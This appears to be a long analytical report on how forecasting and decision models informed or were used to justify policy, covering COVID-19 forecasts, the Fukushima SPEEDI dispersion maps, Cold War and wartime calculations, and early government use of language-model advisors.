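On 17 April IHME published dates when each state might begin to relax its restrictions. Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii could consider it from 4 May, provided they had testing and contact tracing in place, while others might have to wait until late June or July. Each date was when IHME estimated that a state would have fewer than one infection per million people. The dates relied on the weakest part of the model, its projection of how fast deaths would fall. If deaths fell as fast as they had risen, a state would reach that level within weeks, but with a slow decline it might take months.

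KQED reported that the forecasts were influencing White House thinking about reopening, but did not connect them to a particular decision. Trump announced his reopening plan on 16 April, the day before IHME published its dates. There is little public evidence that officials relied too much on the falling curve that month, though they may well have.

### The cubic curve

A *Washington Post* investigation, summarised in KFF Health News' *A Story Of Desperation And Dysfunction*, found that Trump wanted data to justify reopening and that a small team under the economist Kevin Hassett built its own model. Many in the White House took the model to predict fewer deaths, according to The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions*, and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner embraced it.

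On 5 May the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published a chart of daily deaths with a red line labelled as a "cubic fit". The line fell almost to zero by 15 May. One can get a very similar line by fitting a cubic polynomial to the logarithm of daily deaths:

ln(deaths) = a + bt + ct² + dt³

When d is zero and c is negative, this is the bell curve again, so in this form the method closely resembles IHME's. The extra term lets the line fit past ups and downs more closely. Beyond the last data point, however, it soon outweighs the other terms, and if d is negative it pulls the line down faster and faster, regardless of how the virus is actually spreading.

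The economist Justin Wolfers told Vice that the US was still recording about 20,000 new cases a day and that people can die two weeks after infection. Many of the people who would die in the next ten days were therefore already infected. The Council replied that fitting curves can "improve data visualization". That defence doesn't apply to this curve, which continued past the last data point, beside real forecasts. In mid-May, more than 1,000 Americans were still dying of COVID-19 each day.

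Vice repeats the *Post*'s report that officials were using the cubic fit, among other models, to make decisions about reopening. But the chart probably changed few minds, because Trump had wanted to reopen since March and IHME expected 31 states to have eased their rules by 11 May.

### IHME's defence and its new model

In April, Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, defended the changing totals as "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". He was right about the national total until 4 May, when the central forecast jumped to 134,475, well above the top of the range published five days earlier.

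*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends the model by arguing that critics misread a conditional projection as a forecast. The model assumed that states would keep social distancing in place. On this reading, it projected roughly 60,000 deaths even if everybody followed the rules, and a reader who understood that would have been more worried about reopening.

IHME's forecasts did assume that social distancing would continue, and many people ignored that condition. But the end of distancing cannot explain the errors of late April, when deaths were already far above the decline IHME had forecast. Most people who died then had caught the virus in the first half of the month, before states began to reopen. IHME also called its figures forecasts.

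On 4 May, IHME introduced a model that combined the old curve with a simulation of transmission. It used data on people's movement, population density, testing and temperature, and it could predict a new rise if states relaxed their rules. In an update reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute* (2020), IHME attributed the higher total partly to increased movement and partly to the new method, which gave longer peaks and slower declines.

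The new central forecast was about 14 per cent below the toll recorded in August, compared with 54 per cent below for the forecast of 29 April. But its first next-day forecasts were worse. Marchant and colleagues found that only 45 per cent of states fell inside the forecast range for 2 May, and most of the misses were too high.

### Combining the forecasts

Jewell and colleagues had advised policymakers to consult several models. In April 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which made this much easier. The Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them each week into one *ensemble* forecast, which the CDC published.

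*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, up to October 2021, against a baseline that set next week's deaths equal to last week's. Nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble did best, with 39 per cent less error than the baseline, and its 95 per cent ranges included the actual death count 90 per cent of the time. IHME's newer model had 21 per cent less error than the baseline, but its 95 per cent ranges included the actual count only 59 per cent of the time.

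The best single model came close to the ensemble, with 37 per cent less error than the baseline. But nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, and only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one model is 30 per cent too high and another 20 per cent too low, their average is only 5 per cent too high. Averaging doesn't help when the models all err in the same direction, and they tended to forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some of those waves, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80 per cent of the time.

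Accuracy also fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again. IHME's first forecast covered almost 19 weeks, though a hospital deciding how many beds to clear for the April peak needed only the first three or four.

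## The SPEEDI radiation model and the Fukushima evacuation

In 2011, Japanese ministers ordered people away from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant without looking at SPEEDI, a model the state had built for such emergencies. Critics regard this as one of the worst failures of the response. They are right that officials had useful maps from the model and did not pass them to the people who needed them, but the maps could not show how far away people needed to move.

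### How SPEEDI turns a release into a dose

SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, simulates how radioactive material spreads through the air. According to ATOMICA (2003), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, a state research institute began developing it in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, to help officials plan evacuations.

The program estimates the wind over the local terrain, moves the material along with it, and converts the resulting concentrations into the dose a person would receive. In simplified form,

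dose rate at a place = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + …

where each q is the amount the plant releases in one hour, and each k is the dose rate at that place for every unit released in that hour. SPEEDI can calculate k from the weather and the terrain, but q has to come from the plant.

In March 2011, SPEEDI never received the reactor data from Fukushima Dai-ichi. *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012), a chapter of the government investigation committee's final report, traces the failure to the earthquake of 11 March, which cut power to a small relay device that sent the data out of the plant. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had tried to connect the device to a backup battery four months earlier, but the cable was too short and TEPCO never finished the job. A longer cable would have made little difference, because the battery might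 have lasted only two hours and the government's data line also failed on the afternoon of the earthquake.

SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount given that the accident eventually released about 900 million billion becquerels. Maps made this way, called *unit-release* maps, show only k. Suppose village A has a k of 10 at noon and 1 in the evening, and village B has the reverse. The maps correctly show that A is worse off at noon and B in the evening. But if the plant releases a hundred times as much in the evening, B receives about nine times as much in total as A, which the maps don't show. They can be used to compare places within the same hour, but not to compare hours or to judge whether any dose is dangerous.

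### Who had the maps

The hourly runs began at 4 p.m. on 11 March, little more than an hour after the earthquake. Chino explains in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013) that each map at first covered 25 by 25 kilometres and extended two hours ahead. The operators sent the maps to the science ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI, and to other agencies, including NISA, then the nuclear regulator. Agencies could also ask for special runs covering a longer period or a particular event.

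The committee found that none of these agencies used the hourly maps to discuss evacuation, because the maps did not show actual doses. Without doses, the maps were a poor basis for deciding how far people should go, but they could still have helped someone choose between two roads, since that only requires knowing which road is likely to have more radiation.

The evacuation decisions had also moved away from the people who knew SPEEDI. Under the emergency manual, a local headquarters five kilometres from the plant was supposed to draft the evacuation orders. But many of its staff could not get there, the earthquake had cut its communications, and the building had no air filters, so everyone had to leave when radiation rose. Ministers instead made the decisions on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, with senior regulators and TEPCO executives. In its interim report of December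 2011, *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, the committee found no sign that anyone from the science ministry was on that floor, and nobody there raised SPEEDI as an option.

At a meeting on 16 March, Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, gave the job of evaluating radiation measurements to the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), an advisory body. Nobody there mentioned SPEEDI, but the science ministry concluded that the NSC should now run it and publish its results, and sent over the two operators. The NSC accepted the operators but did not think it had taken over the system, and after that neither body thought it was responsible for publishing the results.

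US forces received the maps before the Japanese public did. A science ministry official told a parliamentary inquiry in January 2012 that the ministry had begun supplying the maps to US forces, through the Foreign Ministry, on 14 March 2011.

The evidence for the common claim that officials hid the maps to prevent panic is weak for March and stronger for April. The committee's interim report included a claim that someone at a ministry briefing on 15 March had warned of "unnecessary confusion", but others who were there effectively denied it and the committee withdrew the passage. The run discussed at the briefing assumed that all the radioactive material had escaped at once, which had not happened. By mid-April, however, the agencies had nearly agreed to withhold runs based on assumed releases, on the grounds that they would confuse people. Edano overruled the agencies on 25 April and ordered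 them to publish everything, and they finished posting the results by 3 May.

### Circles and the wind

The government drew its evacuation zones as circles around the plant. The committee later compared each evacuation order with the unit-release maps for the same hours.

| Order | Direction in which SPEEDI predicted the material would go |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23: evacuate within 3 km | Out to sea until 5:00 |
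| 12 March, 5:44: evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon; south from 13:00; west from 15:00; north-west to north from 16:00 |
| 12 March, 18:25: evacuate within 20 km | North for an hour, then almost always out to sea until 10:00 |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west until noon; west to north-west from 13:00 to 2:00; then south to south-east |

The changes in wind direction in the table are a good argument for evacuating everyone within a circle around the plant when nobody knows when a release will come. At 5:44 on 12 March the wind was blowing out to sea, so evacuating only the people downwind would have moved nobody. By that evening the predicted plume had swung through south, west and north, and the building around reactor 1 had exploded.

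Further away, the circles fitted the contamination badly. Most of the fallout on land came down in a strip running north-west, well beyond 20 kilometres. The parliamentary commission on the accident, NAIIC, reported in 2012 that 1,800 square kilometres of Fukushima Prefecture could give people a dose of 5 millisieverts or more a year. That is nearly three times the land area inside the 20-kilometre circle, about half of which is sea. (The threshold is a low one. The government later used 20 millisieverts a year to decide which additional areas to evacuate.)

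### The road from Namie

Namie is a long, narrow town that runs inland from the coast near the plant. Its officials first moved residents to an outlying part of the town. On the morning of 15 March, the mayor heard that this area was also dangerous and decided to move them to the city of Nihonmatsu, about 50 kilometres away. The town had learned about the accident mostly from television and radio.

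The interim report stated that the evacuees travelled in exactly the same direction as the plume. The final report stated more cautiously that the plume turned north-west that afternoon, so people who left at around 3 p.m. probably travelled along with it, while those who left in the morning may have escaped it. The same was true of residents of Minamisoma, many of whom went to Iitate and Kawamata, where some of the fallout landed.

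Officials had maps that could have helped these people. At 2:32 that morning the local headquarters received a 24-hour run that showed material going south until late morning and north-west in the evening. At 6:51 NISA received another, which predicted heavy ground contamination to the north-west. Either map would have supported a simple message to leave before noon or stay indoors until the next day, and officials had eight hours to send it.

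The science ministry did use one of the maps, and later reported that SPEEDI had helped it send a monitoring team straight to the high-dose area in the north-west. That evening one of its cars measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie, thousands of times the normal level. A person outdoors there would receive one millisievert in about three hours.

### Measurements did not speed things up

Officials were also slow to act on measurements, which suggests that distrust of the model was not the main problem. US aircraft surveyed the area from 17 to 20 March, and the maps reached NISA and the science ministry by the 20th. The committee could not establish whether NISA's leaders ever saw them. Nobody sent the maps to the NSC, whose job was to evaluate such data, until the science ministry asked for them to be sent on the 21st.

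Meanwhile, the NSC was using SPEEDI in reverse, to estimate the size of the release from radiation measurements. A measurement is roughly the release, q, multiplied by the value k on the unit-release map, so dividing the measurement by k gives an estimate of q. On 23 March the NSC used such estimates to calculate thyroid doses for infants and found high values outside the evacuation zone, to the north-west and the south. It told the prime minister, Naoto Kan, and published a map of the doses that day.

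Kan and his advisers noted that the calculation assumed an infant who spent 24 hours a day outdoors. They left the zones unchanged and asked for measurements of children's thyroids. Teams examined children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate in the last week of March and found none above the screening level, equivalent to a thyroid dose of 100 millisieverts in an infant. This was a sensible way to check a model whose estimates were probably too high. But the teams measured only iodine in the thyroid, and people were also living on contaminated ground. According to NAIIC, about a month passed before the government evacuated the worst areas outside the original zone.

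### What the inquiries disagreed about

The two official inquiries seem to contradict each other. The government's committee wrote that towns and residents could probably have chosen better routes and directions with unit-release maps. NAIIC wrote that without data on the release, SPEEDI's output was "not accurate or reliable enough to use in delineating evacuation zones".

Both statements can be true, because one is about evacuation routes and the other is about evacuation zones. The committee thought the government would presumably have drawn the same zones even if somebody had mentioned SPEEDI on the fifth floor. It added only that ministers might then have considered how venting the reactors related to the direction of the evacuation.

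The inquiries differed over what Japan should do next. Chino reports that the committee wanted officials to actively use SPEEDI, while NAIIC thought predictions had limited value for evacuation and wanted better monitoring. The Japanese government had already agreed with the committee. In a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted in Isotope News (2014), it accepted that it should have used the runs to guide evacuation and published them from the start.

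NAIIC also found that a misunderstanding had made the scandal look worse. Many people thought the map of 23 March was a forecast the government had withheld, but the NSC had worked it out from later measurements. Officials had, however, failed to publish other maps that pointed north-west on the morning of 15 March.

### Testing the maps against the monitors

In September 2012 Fukushima Prefecture published readings from monitoring posts near the plant, which let Chino compare SPEEDI's maps with measurements. Chino was not a neutral judge, having worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the successor of the institute that built SPEEDI. However, the comparison includes failures as well as successes.

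On the afternoon of 12 March and on 15 and 16 March, the hourly maps followed the plume as it changed direction, but were often one to three hours late. They failed on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the air was almost still and small amounts of radioactive material drifted in several directions. On most of 13 and 14 March the plume was over the sea, where there were no monitoring posts to check the maps against.

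The special runs did better because they added up many hours, so errors in timing partly cancelled out. One of them covered the venting of reactor 1 on 12 March, when workers released gas to lower the pressure. NISA received a map of the likely effects by 1:42 p.m., shortly before the gas escaped. It showed the dose rising in the direction of Kamihatori, under six kilometres north-west of the plant. At 3 p.m. the monitoring post there recorded 1,590 microsieverts an hour, while people nearby were still evacuating.

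The SPEEDI maps deserved some weight in March 2011, even though nobody had shown that the model could predict doses in a real accident. A unit-release map is mostly a short-range wind forecast, and people rely on those every day. An error of two hours hardly matters to a mayor deciding whether to leave in the morning or wait until the next day, although it matters a great deal to a driver at three in the afternoon when the wind is turning.

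Chino did not estimate how much exposure the maps could have prevented, and the benefit would probably have been modest for most people. NAIIC cites estimates for about 14,000 residents of three relatively contaminated towns and villages. Over four months, 57 per cent received 1 millisievert or less from sources outside the body, and 0.7 per cent received 10 or more. A few hours on the wrong road could add about a millisievert. Weeks of living in the worst areas could add far more, but measurements alone were enough to identify those areas. A warning about the plume would have helped most with the iodine people breathed in, which these figures leave out.

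Moving more people could also have done harm. The government's orders displaced 146,520 people, and 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that March from complications of the evacuation.

### Evacuation by measurement

A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), replaced NISA and the NSC in 2012. In October 2014 it decided that officials should not use SPEEDI's results in evacuation decisions. According to the campaign group FoE Japan (2015), the NRA argued that it was dangerous to evacuate people on the assumption that a model could accurately predict the timing, size and reach of a release.

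*Sheltering or Evacuation?* (Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2016) describes the evacuation rules that replaced those used in 2011. Within about five kilometres of a plant, officials act on the state of the reactor, before any radioactive material escapes. Out to about 30 kilometres, they rely mainly on measured radiation, ordering evacuation at 500 microsieverts an hour and temporary relocation at 20. The inner-zone rule is a clear improvement on 2011 because officials can act without a forecast or a working monitor.

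The outer zone depends on instruments that may fail in the same disaster as the reactor. The prefecture had 23 monitoring stations around the Fukushima plants. The tsunami carried away four, and after the communication line failed, only one could still send data. Fifteen kept recording until their fuel ran out around 15 March, but nobody saw the readings until later. Toshiki Iwasaki, then president of the Meteorological Society of Japan, said that monitors give no advance warning and can miss material passing overhead. The society wanted officials to use unit-release maps alongside measurements, as a guide to relative danger. Iwasaki claimed that this might cause false alarms but would never miss a real danger. That claim is too strong, because on a still morning the map can show the wrong direction.

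The NRA's argument does not really apply to the society's proposal, which did not require predicting the size or timing of a release. The 2015 revision of the guidelines also removed the use of forecasts that was best supported by the events of 2011. FoE Japan quoted the deleted text in a list of questions to the regulator. The text covered cases where a plant was about to release radioactive gas deliberately, so the start time would be known, and it provided for using weather and dispersion forecasts as reference information for evacuating residents.

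Local governments objected too. The National Governors' Association sent proposals to the national government in July 2015, and ministers replied on 11 March 2016. According to Kyoto City's summary of the decision, local governments may use dispersion calculations to plan ahead, with technical and financial help from the state. During an accident, the state will not prevent them from consulting such calculations "on their own judgement and responsibility". The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes record that the association's chairman, Governor Yamada of Kyoto, thanked the ministers at the meeting and specifically mentioned the use of SPEEDI in a disaster.

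The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) calls this "an abnormal situation" in which the regulator has failed in its duty to local governments and citizens. It recommends that the NRA write common rules for combining predictions with measurements and settle who is responsible for evacuation decisions. Under the 2016 policy, a governor may act on a map like the one NISA received at 6:51 on 15 March, but the national government would not consider it when issuing evacuation orders.

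## Models used to justify decisions already made

*Legitimation* means using a model to justify a decision reached on other grounds. A minister who has already chosen a policy may cite a model to win over parliament, or to have someone else to blame if the policy fails.

Using a model to justify a decision already made looks much like over-reliance from outside, but it needs a different remedy. Hearing how often such forecasts fail may lead a leader who trusts a forecast too much to change course, but it won't sway one who chose the policy first. In that case, the legislators, allies or voters who take the forecast as the reason for the decision may still be over-relying on the model.

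### Why officials reach for numbers

The best-known argument on this subject, from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), is that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mostly when outsiders distrust their judgement. Porter's *Culture of Objectivity* (1996) explains that unspoken expertise works best in tightly knit groups, while explicit, impersonal reasoning suits large audiences of strangers. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences and had to defend its choices against rival agencies. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, such disputes within the federal bureaucracy encouraged increasingly elaborate cost-benefit analysis.

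Porter's argument fits McNamara's civilian analysts well, since they had to overrule generals with far more military experience. It fits the Vietnam body counts less well, because generals also demanded them from their own subordinates.

*Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975), a RAND critique written for the Air Force, described how judgements could pass for measurements. Analysts used detailed simulations of small battles partly "to advocate specific weapon concepts". For larger battles they often used firepower scores. In a 1973 Army manual for running field exercises, a rifle scored 1 at 300 metres, a machine gun 6, a tank 32 and a TOW anti-tank missile 60, and a unit's score was the sum for all its weapons. This is a reasonable way to referee a mock battle, but analysts put similar sums into models of whole campaigns, and some presented them as measures of how effective a force would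 be. A weapon's value depends on the target and terrain, so a TOW is worth far more than 60 rifles against a tank on an open plain but far less against infantry in a wood.

Stockfisch also found that organisations took one another's untested output as fact and fed it into their own models. He wanted readers to ask of any number whether it came from a model or a measurement, whether anyone had tested it independently, and who had filtered it on its way up. He put much of the blame on the decision-makers who used the studies, because they created the incentives. Five years later, GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) reported that the Pentagon was spending about $250 million a year on quantitative studies, and that these often helped to justify weapons and force plans.

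Leaders can also use numbers to spread blame. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes common methods, such as handing a decision to somebody else or following a fixed rule so that nobody seems to have chosen. A model can help leaders do both, and so could an AI system.

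### Informing or justifying?

Three questions help to tell whether a model informed a decision or was used to justify one already made. Did the leader decide before anyone ran the model? Would a different output have changed the decision? Did the government publish the results it didn't want?

A decision made before the modeling suggests legitimation but doesn't prove it, because the leader may honestly mean to drop the plan if the check goes badly. The second question is closest to the definition of legitimation, and the best evidence on it is an episode in which the leader received a different number and had to respond.

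A ministry can make almost any policy look good by choosing which studies to publish. Suppose it orders five independent studies of a useless plan, and each has a one-in-five chance of making the plan look good. The chance that at least one favours the plan is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the ministry publishes only a favourable one, readers will be misled even if that study was done properly.

### Cherwell's arithmetic

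Lord Cherwell, born Frederick Lindemann, was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a short paper about "dehousing" the German population by bombing. He expected Britain to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and each to drop about 40 tons of bombs before it was lost. German raids on Britain suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. If half the bombs landed on built-up areas,

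10,000 × 40 × ½ × (100 to 200) = 20 to 40 million people homeless

About 22 million Germans lived in the country's 58 largest towns, so Cherwell concluded that bombing could drive most of them from their homes. He had little doubt that this would break their spirit.

That last step did not come from the arithmetic, and the evidence for it was poor. Cherwell cited the effects of raids on Hull and Birmingham, but Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, who ran the survey of those cities, had found no panic in either.

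According to C. P. Snow, the novelist and physicist who made the quarrel famous in 1960, Henry Tizard thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high, and Blackett thought it was six times too high. Tizard, who had helped to bring radar into service, was less opposed to the bombing than the popular account suggests. In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, he argued that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. The same day, he told Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, that he did not disagree with the policy but that it needed a much larger scale to succeed (*Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42*).

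The government had made its main decision before Cherwell's paper. On 14 February, six weeks earlier, the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians. The exact number also mattered little to Cherwell. In *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, Cherwell (1942) replied that even a campaign based on Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. Dividing the original estimate by five still leaves 4 to 8 million people homeless.

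The paper was probably more important in the argument over resources. Bomber Command had critics in Parliament that spring, and Blackett wanted more of its aircraft to hunt U-boats. Sinclair (1942), in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", although he set conditions for building enough bombers. A fivefold error could have mattered here, because the case for giving bombers to Cherwell's campaign depended on what they would achieve. Allied bombing took until 1945 to make about 7.5 million Germans homeless, by the US Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate, and Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun it.

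### How much destruction was enough?

In the early 1960s the US Air Force wanted far more nuclear missiles than McNamara was willing to buy. Alain Enthoven, who ran his systems analysis office, remembered a request for about 2,400 Minuteman missiles, and another adviser, William Kaufmann, remembered one for 10,000. McNamara needed a reason to limit the number. His criterion of *assured destruction* required American forces to be able to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and economy.

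The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises the calculations from Enthoven's 1971 book with K. Wayne Smith. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent and destroy 72 per cent, so the second hundred added much less than the first. McNamara set the requirement at killing 20 to 25 per cent of the population and destroying half of industry.

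The calculations could show that returns were shrinking, but not how many deaths would deter the Soviet government. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged this, calling the percentages a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense". That judgement also changed over time. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) reports that McNamara had at first required the destruction of 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry.

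The percentages did not determine the size of the force either. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Kaufmann said that McNamara and Enthoven wanted land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. Each could then deliver twice what the lower end of the population criterion required. That margin was large, though not absurd if a surprise attack or a technical failure might disable the other two. But Kaufmann thought the figure of 1,000 Minutemen had come "out of the hat" after negotiation. McGeorge Bundy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, wrote that McNamara had chosen a number Congress would find large enough.

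In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Alain Enthoven, 1986*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Enthoven recalls using a curve to show that damage hardly increased beyond about 1,000 missiles. White House advisers replied that the curve was also rather flat between 800 and 1,000, and Enthoven conceded that they had a reasonable point. His remaining argument was political. The administration was already cutting many other bombers and missiles while people feared a Soviet build-up, and there was a limit to how much it could cut.

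The analysis therefore gave McNamara a good reason to refuse 10,000 missiles, but no particular reason to prefer 1,000 to 800. Kaufmann called assured destruction a "white lie" intended mainly to fend off the Air Force. He and Enthoven agree that it never replaced the war plan, which kept its options for attacking military targets. Many people assumed that it had, so the public debated assured destruction as a strategy for destroying cities when it was a rule for buying weapons.

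### The enemy total in 1967

The attrition strategy in Vietnam required an estimate of the enemy's total strength as well as a count of its dead. CIA analysts in Washington had largely accepted the figures of MACV, the American command in Saigon. CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* gives sensible reasons for this: MACV had more raw intelligence, more analysts and direct responsibility for the assessment. But Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from new evidence that MACV's total was much too low, mainly because MACV had undercounted guerrillas and part-time village militia. In mid-1967 Washington proposed raising the total.

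The two sides argued at conferences in Honolulu, at CIA headquarters in Langley and in Saigon. According to Blood's *Intelligence drama three act tragedy*, they seemed close to agreement until MACV's intelligence staff got new leaders. The clearest evidence of motive is a 20 August cable from Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, quoted in Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. Counting everyone would give a total of more than 420,000, but MACV had been telling reporters the total was about 299,000. Abrams wanted the militia removed from the figures because the command had been projecting an image of success and the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher number.

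The CIA gave way in Saigon and agreed to mention the militia in the estimate without giving a number. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* gives the final total as 208,000 and quotes a CIA historian who called the result a "rout" of the agency's efforts.

MACV had a respectable argument for leaving militia out of the enemy total. Many were teenagers or old people with few weapons, and adding them to trained soldiers gave a combined figure that meant little. But Abrams was worried about press coverage. MACV also had no reliable way to keep militia out of the body count, so it could count a dead villager as an enemy loss even though the enemy total had never included that person. This made the crossover point look closer than it was.

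In this case, the command did receive an unwelcome number. It kept claiming progress and changed what it counted, which directly answers the second question.

Whether this was deliberate deception is still disputed. Adams accused military intelligence of it in a 1975 magazine article, which Moïse, a historian of the war, lists in a guide to the controversy. In reply to a related complaint, the CIA said Adams had been able to put his views to most of its senior officers working on Vietnam. If so, he lost the argument inside the agency despite being heard. Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS over a programme based on the charges, but withdrew the suit in 1985 before the jury could decide.

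### "Following the science"

British ministers often said in 2020 that they were "following the science". Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, at first liked the phrase because it showed they were listening, but he soon changed his mind. He said in evidence that ministers had wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times", according to The Independent's *Patrick Vallance says ministers knew ‘following the science’ mantra was damaging*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the phrase, together with the secrecy of economic advice, gave a misleading impression that decisions rested solely on what SAGE, the scientific advisory group, had said. It thought this impression might have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts received.

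Dominic Cummings made a stronger accusation in 2021. The Conversation's *The UK government's pandemic response was often not guided by the science* reports that he told MPs Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had used the scientists as shields so he could blame them if things went wrong. Cummings was hardly a neutral witness, and Iacobucci notes in *Covid-19* that he had not given the committee documents to support his many allegations. But Iacobucci also reports that when Hancock appeared before the same MPs, he blamed "scientific consensus" for some of the government's main failings.

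Modellers came under suspicion in December 2021, when SPI-M, the UK government's modelling committee, published scenarios for the fast-spreading Omicron variant. Without further restrictions, deaths peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan noticed that one team had assumed Omicron was as severe as the earlier Delta variant. They calculated that if Omicron were milder, Covid patients would fill only a third as many hospital beds as at the January 2021 peak. The journalist Fraser Nelson asked Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M, why the scenarios left out a milder Omicron. Nelson's *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* quotes Medley's reply: "We generally model what we are asked to model." Medley added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision.

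The published runs do not support reading this exchange as a confession that ministers ordered gloomy results to justify a lockdown, though it sounds like one when taken alone. A statement by SPI-M-O (2021), dated the day after the exchange, includes runs in which Omicron was 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent as severe as Delta. Medley later told a committee of the UK Parliament that work dated 13 December had already considered severity as low as 10 per cent of Delta's. He also said that nobody told the modellers what to model, and that they discussed the questions with officials because there was no point in answering ones that didn't interest the government. Nelson recounts in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* that ministers then decided against a lockdown, so any attempt to use the scenarios to justify one failed.

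Nelson's complaint about likelihood was more justified. The modellers deliberately gave no probabilities because they could not predict how the public or the government would behave, so ministers could not tell from the scenarios whether 6,000 deaths a day was a serious possibility or a remote one. Deaths peaked at about 285 a day, less than half the lowest figure in the range. Medley attributed the gap partly to large voluntary changes in behaviour and to a shorter interval between infections than the models assumed.

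He also told the MPs that the worst thing for him would be the government asking, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" An adviser who leaves out a disaster that then happens gets much more blame than one whose worst case never arrives, so advisers have a reason to raise the top of the range even if no minister asks them to.

### The case for justifying decisions with models

A government has to give reasons for what it does, and a published calculation is often easier to attack than an appeal to experience or instinct. Tizard could say which of Cherwell's figures were wrong because Cherwell had written them down. The White House staff used Enthoven's own curve to argue for fewer missiles, and JP Morgan could change one assumption in the Omicron study and report the result. Porter, in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, adds that applying numbers by rule can enforce a kind of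 equality, since nobody gets special treatment.

A number can also fairly summarise a sound judgement. McNamara could not prove that threatening to kill a fifth of the Soviet population would deter an attack, but it was reasonable to think so. A stated figure was also a better limit on spending than the Air Force's list of targets. Presenting the figure to the public as a judgement from the start would have been more honest.

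This defence depends on who can see the calculation. Cherwell's critics worked inside the government, and the public knew nothing of their objections. The Omicron scenarios were public, but they covered only one side of the decision. Freedman's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* defends the modellers against the charge of exaggeration, but points out that nobody had modelled the harm done by restrictions at any time in the pandemic. People who thought a lockdown would do more harm than good could check the estimates of deaths, but they had no estimate of the harm to challenge.

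## How language-model advisors differ from earlier decision models

During the pandemic, British ministers had no model of the harm that restrictions might do. Today a minister can ask a chatbot for a rough estimate of that harm and get an answer within a minute. The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. An *AI advisor* is a general-purpose language model, alone or inside a larger system, that a leader or staff asks for assessments or recommendations.

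### Who asks, and about what

Much of the documented use is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT there for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

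Politicians mostly admit to modest uses. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he uses AI tools, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that an aide consulted ChatGPT before a speech by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The government said it had not used its suggestions.

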